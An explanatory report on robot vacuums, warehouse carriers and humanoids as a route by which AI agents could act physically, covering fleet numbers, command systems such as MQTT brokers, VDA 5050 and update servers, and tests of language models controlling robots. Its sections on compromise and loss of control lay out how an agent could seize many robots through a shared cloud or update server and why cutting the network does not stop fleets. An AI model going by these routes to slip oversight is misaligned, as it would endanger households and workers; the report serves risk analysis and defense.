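# Consumer and warehouse robot fleets as a means for AI agents to act in the physical world

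## What are robot fleets, and how could an AI agent come to use one?

A robot fleet is a set of robots controlled by one command system. That system may belong to a warehouse operator, whose software sends wheeled carriers to fetch shelves, or to a manufacturer, whose cloud service passes orders from phone apps to vacuum cleaners in homes worldwide. A robot vacuum that takes its orders through the maker's servers is part of a fleet, often a very large one, even if its owner thinks of it as a single appliance.

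An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a code editor. Most of these tools are software, so agents mostly produce text, code and changes to files or accounts. An agent can also use a robot as a tool, in which case its commands cause physical movement.

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings or its own position and moves under the control of a program. Its actuators, such as motors and grippers, turn commands into physical movement. A machine's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. A door hinge has one. A vacuum on two driven wheels has two, because it can roll forward or back and it can turn. A loose object in open space has six, three for position and three for orientation, which is why many factory arms have six joints. An arm with fewer joints cannot reach some combinations of position and orientation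 with its tool.

Under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, an industrial robot must be a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's main statistical body, uses this definition for its counts. A robot vacuum doesn't meet this definition and is instead a "service robot", ISO's broad term for robots that do useful work for people or equipment, at home or on the job.

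*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robev and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in its title for systems that have both a body and the ability to reason. Most factory robots can do very little reasoning, and most AI agents have no body. A manufacturer can make an embodied system by building an AI model into a robot. But an agent running in a data center could also get a body by sending orders to one of the many robots that others have built for different purposes.

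### The machines and how many there are

Nobody has a full count of robots. For factory robots, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) collects data from nearly all suppliers and estimates how many machines are still in operation. For service robots, its latest sample covers 238 suppliers, and it does not scale the result up to the whole industry, according to a release published on LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Market research firms fill the gaps with estimates of shipments.

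The table below uses the most recent figure for each kind of machine. The vacuum figure is the sum of two quarterly estimates by the research firm IDC, published on the Chinese finance sites 东方财富网 (*IDC：第一季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货893.6万台 同比增长36.7%*, 2026) and 中金在线 (*IDC：26Q2全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%*, 2026). The mower figure is calculated from IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), in which 1.32 million mowers that need no boundary wire made up 66.2% of the year's mower shipments. The humanoid figure is an estimate by Counterpoint Research, reported on December 4 in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The fixed-arm figure comes from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

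| Kind of machine | Latest figure | What sort of figure | What it can physically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuums | 14.4 million shipped, January to June 2026 | Estimate by IDC, in 东方财富网 and 中金在线 | Roll over one floor, suck up dirt, often mop, and map the rooms; many carry a camera. A few premium models have a small arm for light objects |
| Robot mowers | About 2 million shipped in 2025 | Estimate, worked out from IDC | Drive over a lawn and cut grass with spinning blades |
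| Companion robots | No separate figure in IFR's release | None | Talk, listen, watch and sometimes roll about; lift little or nothing |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | No separate figure in IFR's release | None | Climb stairs, cross rough ground and carry sensors or modest loads; need an add-on arm to handle objects |
| Humanoids | Over 38,000 shipped, January to September 2026 | Estimate by Counterpoint, in 东方财富网 | Walk, or roll on a wheeled base, and move two arms; hands range from simple stumps to jointed fingers |
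| Warehouse carriers | 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025 | Sales by a sample of suppliers, in LiveNews.co.nz; not a full count | Lift and carry shelves, pallets or bins across a floor; most cannot grasp single items |
| Fixed arms | 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 | Estimate of the installed base by IFR | Grip, weld, paint and assemble with great precision, within reach of a bolted base |

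Only the bottom row shows machines in use. The other figures are sales or shipments over six to twelve months, and since a vacuum lasts for years, far more than 14 million are in use. IDC's estimates add up to about 53 million home cleaning robots of all types, including window and pool cleaners, shipped between January 2025 and June 2026. An agent could not reach all of these over a network, because some were still in storage at the end of that period and some owners never connect theirs to the internet. IDC noted that leading brands had stocked up European warehouses for spring sales. The order of magnitude still looks solid. IFR counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, and IDC separately estimated 32.7 million for home cleaning robots alone.

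The figure for fixed arms is slightly too high, because IFR's total also includes gantries and other factory machines that meet the ISO definition of an industrial robot. Most of the robots in that total are arms. Factories installed more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, 59% of them in China.

### Many wheels, few hands

Few robots can both travel to an object and handle it. The tens of millions of mobile robots that people own can hardly pick anything up. There are also millions of fixed arms, which can pick things up but handle only what a conveyor or a worker brings within reach.

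IDC's estimates show that humanoids are rare compared with home cleaning robots. RoboticsTomorrow's *AGIBOT Tops IDC Robot Ranking in Five Major Application Scenarios* (2026) quotes IDC's figure of about 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports its figure of nearly 25,000 for the first half of 2026. That makes about 43,000 humanoids over the same eighteen months in which makers shipped 53 million home cleaning robots, or about one humanoid for every 1,200 cleaning robots. If an agent gained control of a connected robot at random, it would almost certainly be a vacuum cleaner.

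Even the 43,000 overstates how many humanoids do useful handling work. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that entertainment, research and the recording of training data took more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing took 13%, and warehousing and logistics took 5%, or about 1,100 of Counterpoint's total of 22,000. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that deal with the public in places such as parks and shops. IFR describes most current uses of humanoids as specialized and says they often need a human to operate the robot remotely.

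The humanoid figures are also the least reliable in the table. For 2025, IFR counted about 7,000, the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, according to TechNode (2026), and IDC's figure was 18,000. Part of the gap arises because IFR counts only robots taller than 140 centimeters that are meant for commercial work. This excludes the small models that Counterpoint calls the workhorses of entertainment and research, such as the G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree. Estimates for the first half of 2026 also vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a different Chinese industry report that put shipments from China at over 40,000.

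Even by the highest estimate, there are hundreds of cleaning robots for each humanoid. Growth will not close the gap soon. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that humanoid shipments will nearly double every year and pass 510,000 by 2030, which would still be less than a sixtieth of the number of home cleaning robots shipped in 2025.

Robots without hands also matter, since a vacuum with a camera can look around a home and a mower has blades. IDC expects cleaning robots to link up with door locks, cameras and air conditioners. If they do, the account that controls a vacuum may also come to control those devices.

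### Three routes to a robot

An agent could come to command a robot in three ways.

One way an AI agent could come to use a robot is by getting permission from whoever controls it, with or without payment. For example, an agent with a budget could book a robot from a rental company for an afternoon.

An agent can also control robots through an API that its user has connected. An API is a documented interface through which one program gives commands to another program or to a device. For example, a person links an AI assistant to their robot vacuum's account, and the assistant starts a cleaning run while they are out.

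The last route is compromise, which means gaining control of a device or service without its owner's permission. For example, an agent could exploit a flaw in a manufacturer's cloud service and send commands to customers' robots.

A household API mostly gives an agent access to the robots the household owns, which, judging from the table, will be one vacuum and perhaps a mower. An agent with money can rent time on rarer and more capable machines, but the bill grows with every robot added. Compromising robots avoids this per-robot cost if the flaw is in a service that many of them share. For this reason, the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a single software update could put millions of robots in the service of a hostile AI.

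A manufacturer's server should make two checks before it passes a command, such as an order to start cleaning, to a robot. The command arrives with some proof of identity, typically a token, which is a long string of characters that the server issued when the user logged in. The server first checks who or what is sending the command (authentication) by confirming that the token is genuine and finding the account it belongs to. It should then check whether that account may give that command to that particular robot (authorization). If both checks succeed, the robot receives the order and starts cleaning.

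A service can easily implement authentication correctly but still get authorization wrong. For example, it might confirm that a sender is a registered customer, then let that customer command a robot in a stranger's house.

With paid access or a connected API, the agent passes both checks legitimately. However, a server that receives only a token cannot distinguish the owner using a phone from an agent acting in the owner's name. Neither check covers the purpose of a command, either. If an agent is authorized to start the vacuum, the server will accept the command even at three in the morning or for a reason the agent's user would hate.

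### Loss of control

AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which an AI system acts against its overseers' wishes and they cannot readily correct or stop it. A runaway robot alone does not meet that definition. If a carrier with a broken sensor crashes into a rack, that is a malfunction, and somebody can press the emergency stop. An agent that uses a robot is not necessarily out of control either, since nearly all such agents will be following someone's instructions.

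When an agent that its overseers can no longer steer has access to robots, how it got that access greatly affects how people can cut it off. If the agent was given permission, a person can withdraw it: a rental company can cancel a booking, and a user can disconnect an API if they notice that something is wrong. If the agent hacked its way in, the owner or manufacturer has to find the intrusion and shut the agent out.

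For each route, we need to establish whether it exists today and what it would give an AI system that the system lacks. The second question is harder to answer than it looks, because robots are not the only way for an agent to get something done in the physical world. An agent with an internet connection and some money can order goods or pay a person to move a box by hand.

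## How are thousands of robots commanded at once?

A fleet's command system usually sends each robot a short message, such as "clean the kitchen" or "take this shelf to station 7", and a computer on the robot works out the wheel movements. This lets one server command thousands of robots over an ordinary network. It also means that a person or AI agent in control of the server doesn't automatically control the robots' motors.

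### From a tap on the phone to a turning wheel

Suppose an owner opens a vacuum's app and taps the kitchen on the map. The app sends a request to the manufacturer's cloud, along with the token from the owner's last login. If the cloud service verifies who sent the request and that they are allowed to control the robot, it writes a message for the robot containing the kitchen's number on the stored map and perhaps a suction level.

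A command goes to a message broker, a server that passes commands and status reports between robots, apps and the manufacturer's cloud. Many brokers for household devices use MQTT (Message Queuing Telemetry Transport), a protocol in which programs publish messages to named channels called topics. Each robot typically has one topic for commands and another for status. It subscribes to its command topic and receives whatever the cloud service publishes there.

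The robot vacuum normally opens the connection itself because home routers block most incoming connections. It contacts the broker when it powers up and then keeps the connection open.

When the vacuum connects, it has to prove which vacuum it is. In a well-built system it does this with a device certificate, a small file that links the robot's identity to a public key and carries the manufacturer's digital signature. The matching private key stays on the robot, ideally in a chip that prevents it from being copied out. The robot signs some data with the private key, and the broker checks the signature against the certificate. The broker can then limit the robot to its own topics, but this limit is a separate setting. Without it, a broker may identify every robot correctly and still let each one read the others' messages.

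Once the command arrives, the onboard computer finds the kitchen on its map, plans a route and starts driving. Many times a second it sends target speeds to a motor controller, a small chip that adjusts the current until each wheel turns at the right rate. Sensors measure how far the wheels have turned, and the onboard computer combines this with laser or camera readings to estimate the robot's position. It then publishes a status report with the position, the battery level and any faults. The cloud forwards the report to the phone, where a small disc shows the robot moving across the map.

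The messaging is quick. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a home where three AI agents control lights and switches through an MQTT broker. Over 150 commands, it took an average of 117 milliseconds from an agent's message to confirmation that the device had changed, including 36 milliseconds for the trip to the broker. The broker was in the house, so a vacuum that depends on a distant cloud would respond somewhat later. The agents used MQTT, which was already common in home automation, rather than a protocol designed for AI, and a small computer passed their commands to the software that controls the devices.

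An over-the-air update sends new software to a robot through its network connection. Engineers build the new version and sign it with a key, which careful companies store separately from the update server. The robot receives a notice, downloads the file and checks the signature. It then writes the new software to a spare section of memory and restarts. If the new version fails to start, the robot goes back to the old one. Manufacturers often update a small share of their robots first so that a faulty version doesn't disable the whole fleet.

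### From a customer's order to a moving shelf

In a warehouse, a command usually begins with a purchase. The order system looks up which shelf holds the item and which workstation should pack it, then requests a delivery to that workstation. The fleet manager is the software that assigns tasks to robots, routes them and tracks their state. It picks a robot that is free, nearby and charged enough for the job. Traffic control, normally part of the fleet manager, finds a path that won't leave two robots facing each other in an aisle.

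The next step varies between suppliers. One method with a detailed public description is VDA 5050, an interface that the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) and the engineering association VDMA wrote so that one fleet manager could command carriers from different makers. The current version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), represents the floor as a graph, with places as nodes and the routes between them as edges. An order is a list of nodes and edges with actions attached, such as picking up a load.

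The fleet manager releases the route in stretches. In one of VDA's examples, an order contains five nodes and the fleet manager releases the first three. The robot may drive to the third node and has to stop there unless the fleet manager sends another message releasing more of the route. To keep traffic flowing, the fleet manager tries to send that message before the robot arrives. Railway signaling works similarly, since a train may enter only the track that the signals have cleared.

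The fleet manager releases a robot's route in stretches because its messages travel by radio and may arrive late or get lost. VDA specifies MQTT's lowest delivery grade for orders, "best effort", under which MQTT doesn't resend lost messages. The fleet manager therefore can't take back a stretch it has released and has to assume that the robot has already driven it. A cancel command exists, but VDA considers it unreliable for the same reason. The surest way for the fleet manager to halt a robot is to stop releasing more of the route.

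As it drives, the robot publishes its state at least every 30 seconds and whenever something relevant happens, such as a change in load, an error or reaching a new node. At the shelf, it docks underneath, lifts the shelf and drives to the workstation under the same rules.

The carrier stops without a command from the fleet manager if a worker steps in front of it. A laser scanner near the floor monitors an area ahead of the robot, and when something enters that area, a safety controller brakes the robot regardless of its current order. Engineers call a stop "safety-rated" if the scanner, wiring and controller together meet a required level of reliability and bring the robot to a halt when one of them fails. VDA 5050 doesn't cover this function. An earlier version, VDA's *Interface for the communication between automated guided vehicles and a master control* (2024), refers to a separate safety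 standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4.

### What VDA 5050 and Open-RMF standardize

VDA 5050 specifies the format of orders, status reports and connection notices, as well as a list of common actions and how a robot should respond to each. The 2024 version set a design target of at least 1,000 vehicles under one control system. The standard leaves out the logic for directing traffic so that suppliers can still compete on it. It also leaves out cybersecurity, which whoever sets up the message broker has to provide.

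Earlier versions of VDA 5050 suited vehicles that follow fixed tracks. Version 3.0, which VDA (2026) released in April, adds support for robots that plan their own routes. The fleet manager sends such a robot a set of waypoints and a map of zones, such as blocked areas, one-way lanes and places with a speed limit. The robot chooses a path within those rules and reports it to the fleet manager.

For some zones, the robot must request permission each time it enters, and it has to stay out if no answer arrives. The fleet manager can set an expiry time on the permission. If it expires while the robot is inside, the robot follows a fallback that the zone's designer chose in advance. Per-task authorization, a proposed safeguard for AI agents, would apply the same idea to whole tasks.

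Open-RMF (Open Robotics Middleware Framework) works one level above the fleet managers. It is free software that grew out of a project to coordinate hospital robots in Singapore. A hospital may have delivery carts from one maker and cleaning robots from another, each with its own fleet manager, and all of them need the same elevator. Open-RMF connects to each fleet manager through a translating program called a fleet adapter. The adapters post their robots' planned paths to a shared schedule, and when two paths conflict, the software compares alternatives until it finds two that don't. Open-RMF can also assign tasks, call elevators and open doors. Some makers let it set a robot's path, while others let it only pause and resume the robot or see where it is.

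Common interfaces would save an AI agent work, because an agent that can write one valid VDA 5050 order can write orders for carriers from many makers. The agent would still need an account on the fleet manager or the broker to send them.

### Amazon's million robots

In mid-2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot. The fleet was spread over more than 300 sites, an average of roughly 3,000 robots per site, though some sites have far more than others. Fortune (2024) reported thousands of mobile robots in the storage system of a single warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana.

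Nearly all of these machines move things without grasping them. In the most recent figures, Amazon has over a million robots but only a few thousand arms that can pick up goods or packages, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese report on an October 2026 *Ars Technica* interview with Scott Dresser, a vice president in Amazon's robotics business. Those arms make up less than 1% of the fleet, although the company expects their number to more than double in 2026.

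The most common jobs are simple. A Hercules carrier is about 20 centimeters tall, slides under a shelf and can lift 567 kilograms. A Pegasus robot has a small conveyor belt on top and drops packages into the right chute. Proteus moves carts through areas where people walk. When one of the newer Vulcan arms fails to get an item out of a shelf, the job goes to a person, and the shelf may need an extra trip. In early 2025, about 19% of requests went to people because the software found no workable plan. When the arm did try, it succeeded 91% of the time.

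*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes how the company models its floors. As in VDA 5050, the floor is a graph, and a central coordinator issues the tasks. A robot in the model can only drive forward by some number of nodes, rotate by 90 or 180 degrees, load, unload, or wait. Coordination is difficult because hundreds of robots on one floor can produce traffic jams and deadlocks that can't be foreseen from any single robot's route.

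DeepFleet is a set of AI models trained to predict this traffic. The most accurate model overall learned from about 5 million robot-hours of movement data, and the researchers tested it on seven floors excluded from that data. It predicted the next 60 seconds from the current situation. Its predicted paths were off by 8.7 meters on average, even after correction for timing differences. It predicted congestion much better, estimating the share of travel time lost to other robots with an error of 3.4%.

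Amazon announced DeepFleet as a system that "will coordinate" its robots and shorten their travel time by 10%. The DeepFleet paper evaluates predictions but doesn't test the 10% figure. It presents rerouting and rescheduling as later uses.

Amazon is also bringing language models into its operations. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Eluna as an AI agent that helps the staff who run a site make decisions. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (June 2026) covers an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts. These announcements show that a language model can already advise the people who give the orders and that a robot can take an instruction in plain language, but neither describes an AI agent in charge of a fleet.

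### Home and warehouse fleets compared

A home fleet's control system can reach far more robots than a warehouse's, even when both use the same kind of broker. A vacuum maker's cloud may serve every connected robot the company has sold, across dozens of countries, and anyone on the internet can reach its login page. A warehouse fleet manager usually controls the robots in one building over a private network, which an outsider would have to get into first.

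Warehouses also have staff, who will probably notice within minutes if carriers behave strangely and can press an emergency stop or switch off the power. A vacuum that runs at an odd hour in an empty apartment may go unnoticed, but it weighs only a few kilograms, while a loaded Hercules weighs well over half a ton.

Warehouse fleets can also have links to outside systems, which make them a little more like home fleets. VDA explicitly allows brokers in the cloud, a company with hundreds of sites has good reasons to manage some of its software centrally, and suppliers may connect from outside for maintenance.

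Some home devices can run without the maker's cloud. In a ten-minute session on Zhan and colleagues' local setup, 280 operations sent no data outside the home network, whereas ten calls to a cloud AI service sent out about 65 kilobytes. But when they gave one agent more sensor data than its local model could handle, its software switched to a cloud model without notifying anyone, and the messages on the broker looked the same as before. An owner who chooses a local system therefore can't be sure it stays local.

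### Where one party can command many robots

An AI agent, an employee or an intruder could command many robots from any of four places. The table shows what each place typically allows.

| Point of control | Robots within reach | What it can make them do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker permissions | Every robot whose command topic the account may publish to | Anything on the robots' list of accepted commands | Add commands that the robots' software lacks |
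| Fleet manager | Usually one site | Carry loads, change routes, pause, charge, load new maps; often also open doors and call elevators | Drive the motors directly or switch off a separate safety scanner |
| Update server | Potentially every connected robot of a model | Run different software, including different rules for avoiding obstacles | Get past a working signature check without the signing key, or change the hardware |
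| Administrator account | Whatever the service manages | Whatever the account can grant itself, which may include any of the above | Reach systems outside its permissions |

Brokers are easy to overlook because they only pass messages along. Zhan and colleagues tested whether the broker in one home system would reject messages from a misbehaving program that already had valid login details. It accepted messages with no sender, messages under another agent's name, copies of old messages, and commands sent straight to safety-critical topics. Signed messages, protection against replays, and rules about who may publish to which topic are well-known remedies, but the default setup included none of them. A test of one home system doesn't show how commercial robot clouds behave. But Zhan and colleagues also cite a commercial case, the February 2026 breach of about 7,000 DJI Romo vacuums, as an example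 of mass control through compromised credentials.

VDA's interface has a similar problem. It lets the fleet manager order a robot to download new certificates, but VDA warns that the sender of such an order "cannot be verified". VDA therefore requires a secure connection for the download itself and advises checking the new certificates before activating them.

VDA 5050 gives the fleet manager a small set of powerful predefined actions. It can order a robot to shut down, and the interface then offers no way to restart it, so somebody may have to walk over to the robot. It can also reset a robot's estimate of its own position. The predefined actions don't include turning a wheel at a chosen speed or installing new firmware, but manufacturers may add other actions, so someone assessing a particular fleet would need the full list for each model.

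An update server is the most powerful of these points because it can change what a robot does, while a message can only select from what the robot already does. An update can also change the other limits on a robot, since these are largely set by its software. The main protection is signing. If the signing key is kept off the update server, an intruder there can withhold updates but can't get robots to accept a new program. This protection is lost if one administrator account can both sign and release software.

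### What stays on the robot

Some functions, such as balance, need faster responses than a network can reliably provide. Legged robots commonly correct their joint motors several hundred times a second. At 500 corrections a second, the 117 milliseconds that Zhan and colleagues measured for a light switch would span more than 50 corrections, and the robot could fall in the meantime. Walking robots therefore balance with onboard software. This is often a pretrained policy, a neural network that turns simple commands such as "walk forward" into coordinated joint movements. A remote program supplies the direction and speed.

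Collision avoidance also runs on the robot, for the same reason. A vacuum has a bumper and sensors that detect stairs, and an arm that works near people limits its force. An update can alter these protections if they are part of the main software, but those on a separate safety controller with its own sensors, like the scanner on a warehouse carrier, keep working after a faulty or hostile update to the main computer. Consumer robots have more of the software kind, partly because a light, slow machine can do less harm and partly because separate safety hardware costs money.

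Even intact safety protections prevent only some kinds of harm. A scanner keeps a carrier robot from running into a person, but it can't detect that the robot is taking the wrong shelf to the wrong place. Similarly, obstacle avoidance doesn't stop a robot vacuum from filming the room.

Staff can also take control of a robot from its fleet manager. Under VDA 5050, a robot in manual mode clears its current order and rejects new ones until somebody switches it back. A pause button on the robot's side gives staff less control, because the integrator can set the robot up so that the fleet manager can restart it. An emergency stop uses a separate circuit, and on industrial machines a person normally has to be there to reset it.

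### When the connection drops

Under VDA 5050, a robot that loses its connection keeps its order and continues to the last node that the fleet manager released, then waits. If the connection breaks unexpectedly, the MQTT broker sends the fleet manager a "last will", a message that the robot left with the broker in advance. The fleet manager can then route other robots around the disconnected robot.

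A vacuum that loses its connection to the cloud usually finishes its cleaning run and returns to its dock, since it already has the map and the task. Its buttons still work, but the app may not, even from the same room, because the app's commands go through the cloud. For walking robots under remote control, developers commonly set a time limit, and the robot stands still or sits down if no new command arrives within it.

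When Zhan and colleagues switched off the Wi-Fi on a phone running one of their agents, reconnecting to the broker by another path took 35.7 seconds. Almost all the delay came from the network, since reconnecting to the broker took only about 9 milliseconds in a separate test. During the break, the agent could not receive commands or send its activity log, so its overseers would have learned of any action it took just beforehand more than half a minute late.

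Disconnecting a fleet therefore doesn't stop it immediately. It blocks new orders from a distant agent, but carriers finish the stretches of route already released to them, and vacuums may finish cleaning their rooms. It also blocks stop commands sent over the same network, so people have to use the buttons on the machines to stop them.

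## How well can current AI models operate a robot?

The best general-purpose AI models can now pick up and place simple objects with a real robot arm and steer a legged robot that already has walking software. They do both slowly, and they still fail at most delicate work. Their success also depends heavily on the kind of commands they have to send. A model that can sometimes guide a four-legged robot through a maze by sending speeds and directions may be unable to make the same robot stand up when it has to set the force in every joint.

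### Four ways for a model to control a body

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways for a language model to control a robot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the comparison in July.

With direct control, the model chooses every small movement. It receives readings such as joint angles, sends a force for each motor, and repeats this until the task ends. With a written controller, the model writes a program that takes the readings and sets the forces. The program does this many times a second on its own, and the model steps in only to revise it.

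An AI model can also train a new policy through reinforcement learning. A neural network tries movements in a simulator, and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that bring it closer to a goal. The AI model writes the reward formula, designs the network and sets the training schedule, then uses the trained network to control the robot.

The remaining method is to steer a pretrained policy with short commands, such as a walking speed and a turn rate. Such policies are widely available for commercial quadrupeds, and Berman and colleagues expect real deployments to include one. An AI agent that gained control of a walking robot could probably leave balancing to the policy.

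Direct control is easier on a robot arm. The model usually sends the gripper's next movement as seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing. Ordinary software then uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles needed for that movement.

### Project Fetch: getting an unfamiliar robot to work

Before using any of these methods, someone has to connect to the robot, read its sensors and find out which commands it accepts. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a model helps with that. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had to get an off-the-shelf robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

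The work had three stages. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then replaced the controller with a program they wrote themselves, after connecting their own computers to the robot's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). Finally, they had to program the robot to find and fetch the ball on its own.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed some incorrect claims online and gave up on the easiest method. It still had no connection by lunch, so the organizers gave it a hint. But the team without Claude was quicker at writing a basic control program and at working out the robot's position. Neither team got the robot to fetch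 the ball by itself.

The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't precisely estimate how much Claude helped. Anthropic also notes that its staff use Claude every day, so the team without it may have been more disoriented than other people would be.

A single bad command was enough to cause an accident. The team using Claude told its robot to walk at one meter per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five meters away. The robot followed the command until an organizer grabbed it and switched it off.

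Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone. It could not even connect to the robot. Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human teammates. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the opening prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to move on to the next task. The model did the rest in each of three trials.

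Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete all four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes, so the model alone was about 19 times faster than the first team and 38 times faster than the second. Only the team with Claude had completed a fifth task. With that task included, the model took 12 minutes 7 seconds and the team took 264 minutes. Opus 4.7 wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude (1,045 lines against 10,309), and much of the model's code worked on the first try.

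These times cover engineering work, such as connecting to a camera or writing a ball detector, not how fast the robot moved. The model got the robot behind the ball and lined it up, but it controlled the pushes poorly and failed to bring the ball back. The robot was capable of the task, since a researcher with more robotics experience later programmed it to fetch the ball autonomously. Ilie and colleagues attribute the model's failure to the need to quickly and repeatedly see that the ball has rolled off course, relate that to the last push and adjust the next one.

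For an agent trying to use a robot, the engineering result probably matters more than the missed ball. Most people who buy a robot dog could not write software for it in a day, and in 2025 neither could the best Claude model. By mid-2026 a model could do it in a few minutes, provided that a person supplied the cable and the approvals.

### Twelve models, from a pendulum to a humanoid

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies, including six versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests covered textbook control problems, such as keeping a pendulum upright, and four robots: a simulated arm, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, and a simulated and a real Unitree Go2, a quadruped with 12 joints. On the balancing tasks, they paused the simulator while a model worked out its next command, so the scores for direct control of legged robots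 reflect performance with unlimited time.

Even so, the models did badly at the joint level. The best of them, including Opus 4.7 and a stronger Claude model called Mythos Preview, wrote programs that kept the quadruped balanced for nearly two seconds. With direct control, Opus 4.6 could keep the robot balanced but could not get it to stand up. No model ever got a collapsed humanoid to its feet, even when given a graphics processor and four hours to train its own policy. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview did train fairly competent policies for the quadruped.

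The arm had a fixed base and couldn't fall over, so the researchers left the simulator running. They ran each model 200 times on 40 kitchen tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. With direct control, the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the attempts, and Mythos Preview scored highest. Newer models got further before failing than older ones, and they reached, touched and grasped the right object more often.

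Much of the difficulty lay in judging where objects were. On a subset of ten tasks, the researchers gave the models a cursor that they could move over the gripper camera's image to learn which object was under it and how far away that object was. With it, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%. Color-coded depth maps, which provide similar information across the whole image, made little difference.

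Every model also did far better than with direct control when it could call on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. The VLA proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. However, every model did worse than the VLA working alone. Mythos Preview fell further below the VLA's performance than two older Claude models did, because it overruled good proposals too often.

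The language models were more useful on three new tasks that the VLA never completed by itself. Several models succeeded on some attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded on a substantial share. Each model made only 36 attempts, but the results suggest that a general model is worth adding mainly for jobs that the robot's own policy hasn't learned.

In the walking tests, the models controlled a simulated quadruped with a pretrained gait and a forward camera. Eleven tasks tested whether they could find a marked table, get through a maze or return to the start from memory. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 at its best setting, and Opus 4.6 scored about 40. The models often lost track of where they were and which way they faced. A compass reading in degrees helped every model. Practice helped on a simple L-shaped course, where Mythos Preview needed only one example, but on a harder course neither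 it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded after twenty practice runs.

The models showed the same weakness on a real quadruped. The main task was to find a table about 25 feet behind the robot and walk to within a meter of it. Many models stopped too early, and older ones walked past the table while reporting that they were getting closer. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and headed for the glass until someone stopped the robot. Opus 4.6 noticed a trash can, wrongly concluded that it was out of the way, and dragged it along with one of the robot's legs. Every model failed to walk the robot one lap of an office hallway.

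An earlier test, *Butter-Bench* (2025) from the AI testing company Andon Labs, used a machine much closer to the ones in people's homes. Language models controlled a robot vacuum with a camera and were asked to help with household deliveries, such as passing the butter. The models had commands for driving a set distance, turning, docking, taking a photo and going to a point on a map. People then steered the same robot from a computer using the same commands, as the Andon Labs team explains in *LLM robots can't pass butter*. The best model scored 40% and the people averaged 95%. The commands handled the driving, so the gap came from planning, spatial judgment and understanding what the person wanted. The models tested are now more than a year old.

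### Why a slow model can steer a robot but not balance it

Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. When the models that Berman and colleagues tested answered without reasoning first, they managed one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow.

By a rough calculation, a humanoid would fall to the floor before the model's next command arrived. The calculation treats the robot as a stiff pole standing on one point, with its center of mass 0.7 meters above the floor. The time scale of its fall is the square root of that height divided by the acceleration of gravity, √(0.7 ÷ 9.8), or about 0.27 seconds. If the pole starts at rest with a lean of one degree, it leans about 20 degrees after one second.

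A pretrained policy makes the 83 corrections a second on the robot, so the model only has to choose a speed and a direction. The table applies the response times in *Claude plays robotics* to a robot walking at half a meter per second.

| Time between commands | When it applies | Balance corrections due in that time | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 milliseconds | The rate that balancing requires | 1 | 6 millimeters |
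| 2.5 to 5 seconds | Model answers without reasoning | About 210 to 415 | 1.25 to 2.5 meters |
| 5 to 15 seconds | Model also looks at one or two images | About 415 to 1,250 | 2.5 to 7.5 meters |
| 15 to 60 seconds | Opus 4.6 or 4.7 at a high reasoning setting | About 1,250 to 5,000 | 7.5 to 30 meters |

A steering model can cope with these delays by ordering a short walk, letting the robot stop, and checking a new picture before it sends the next command. The pauses slow the robot but don't make it fall. An arm on a table can also wait, because it holds its position between commands. The method fails when something else is moving, such as a rolling ball or a person who steps into the path between commands. The robot then has to rely on its own obstacle avoidance.

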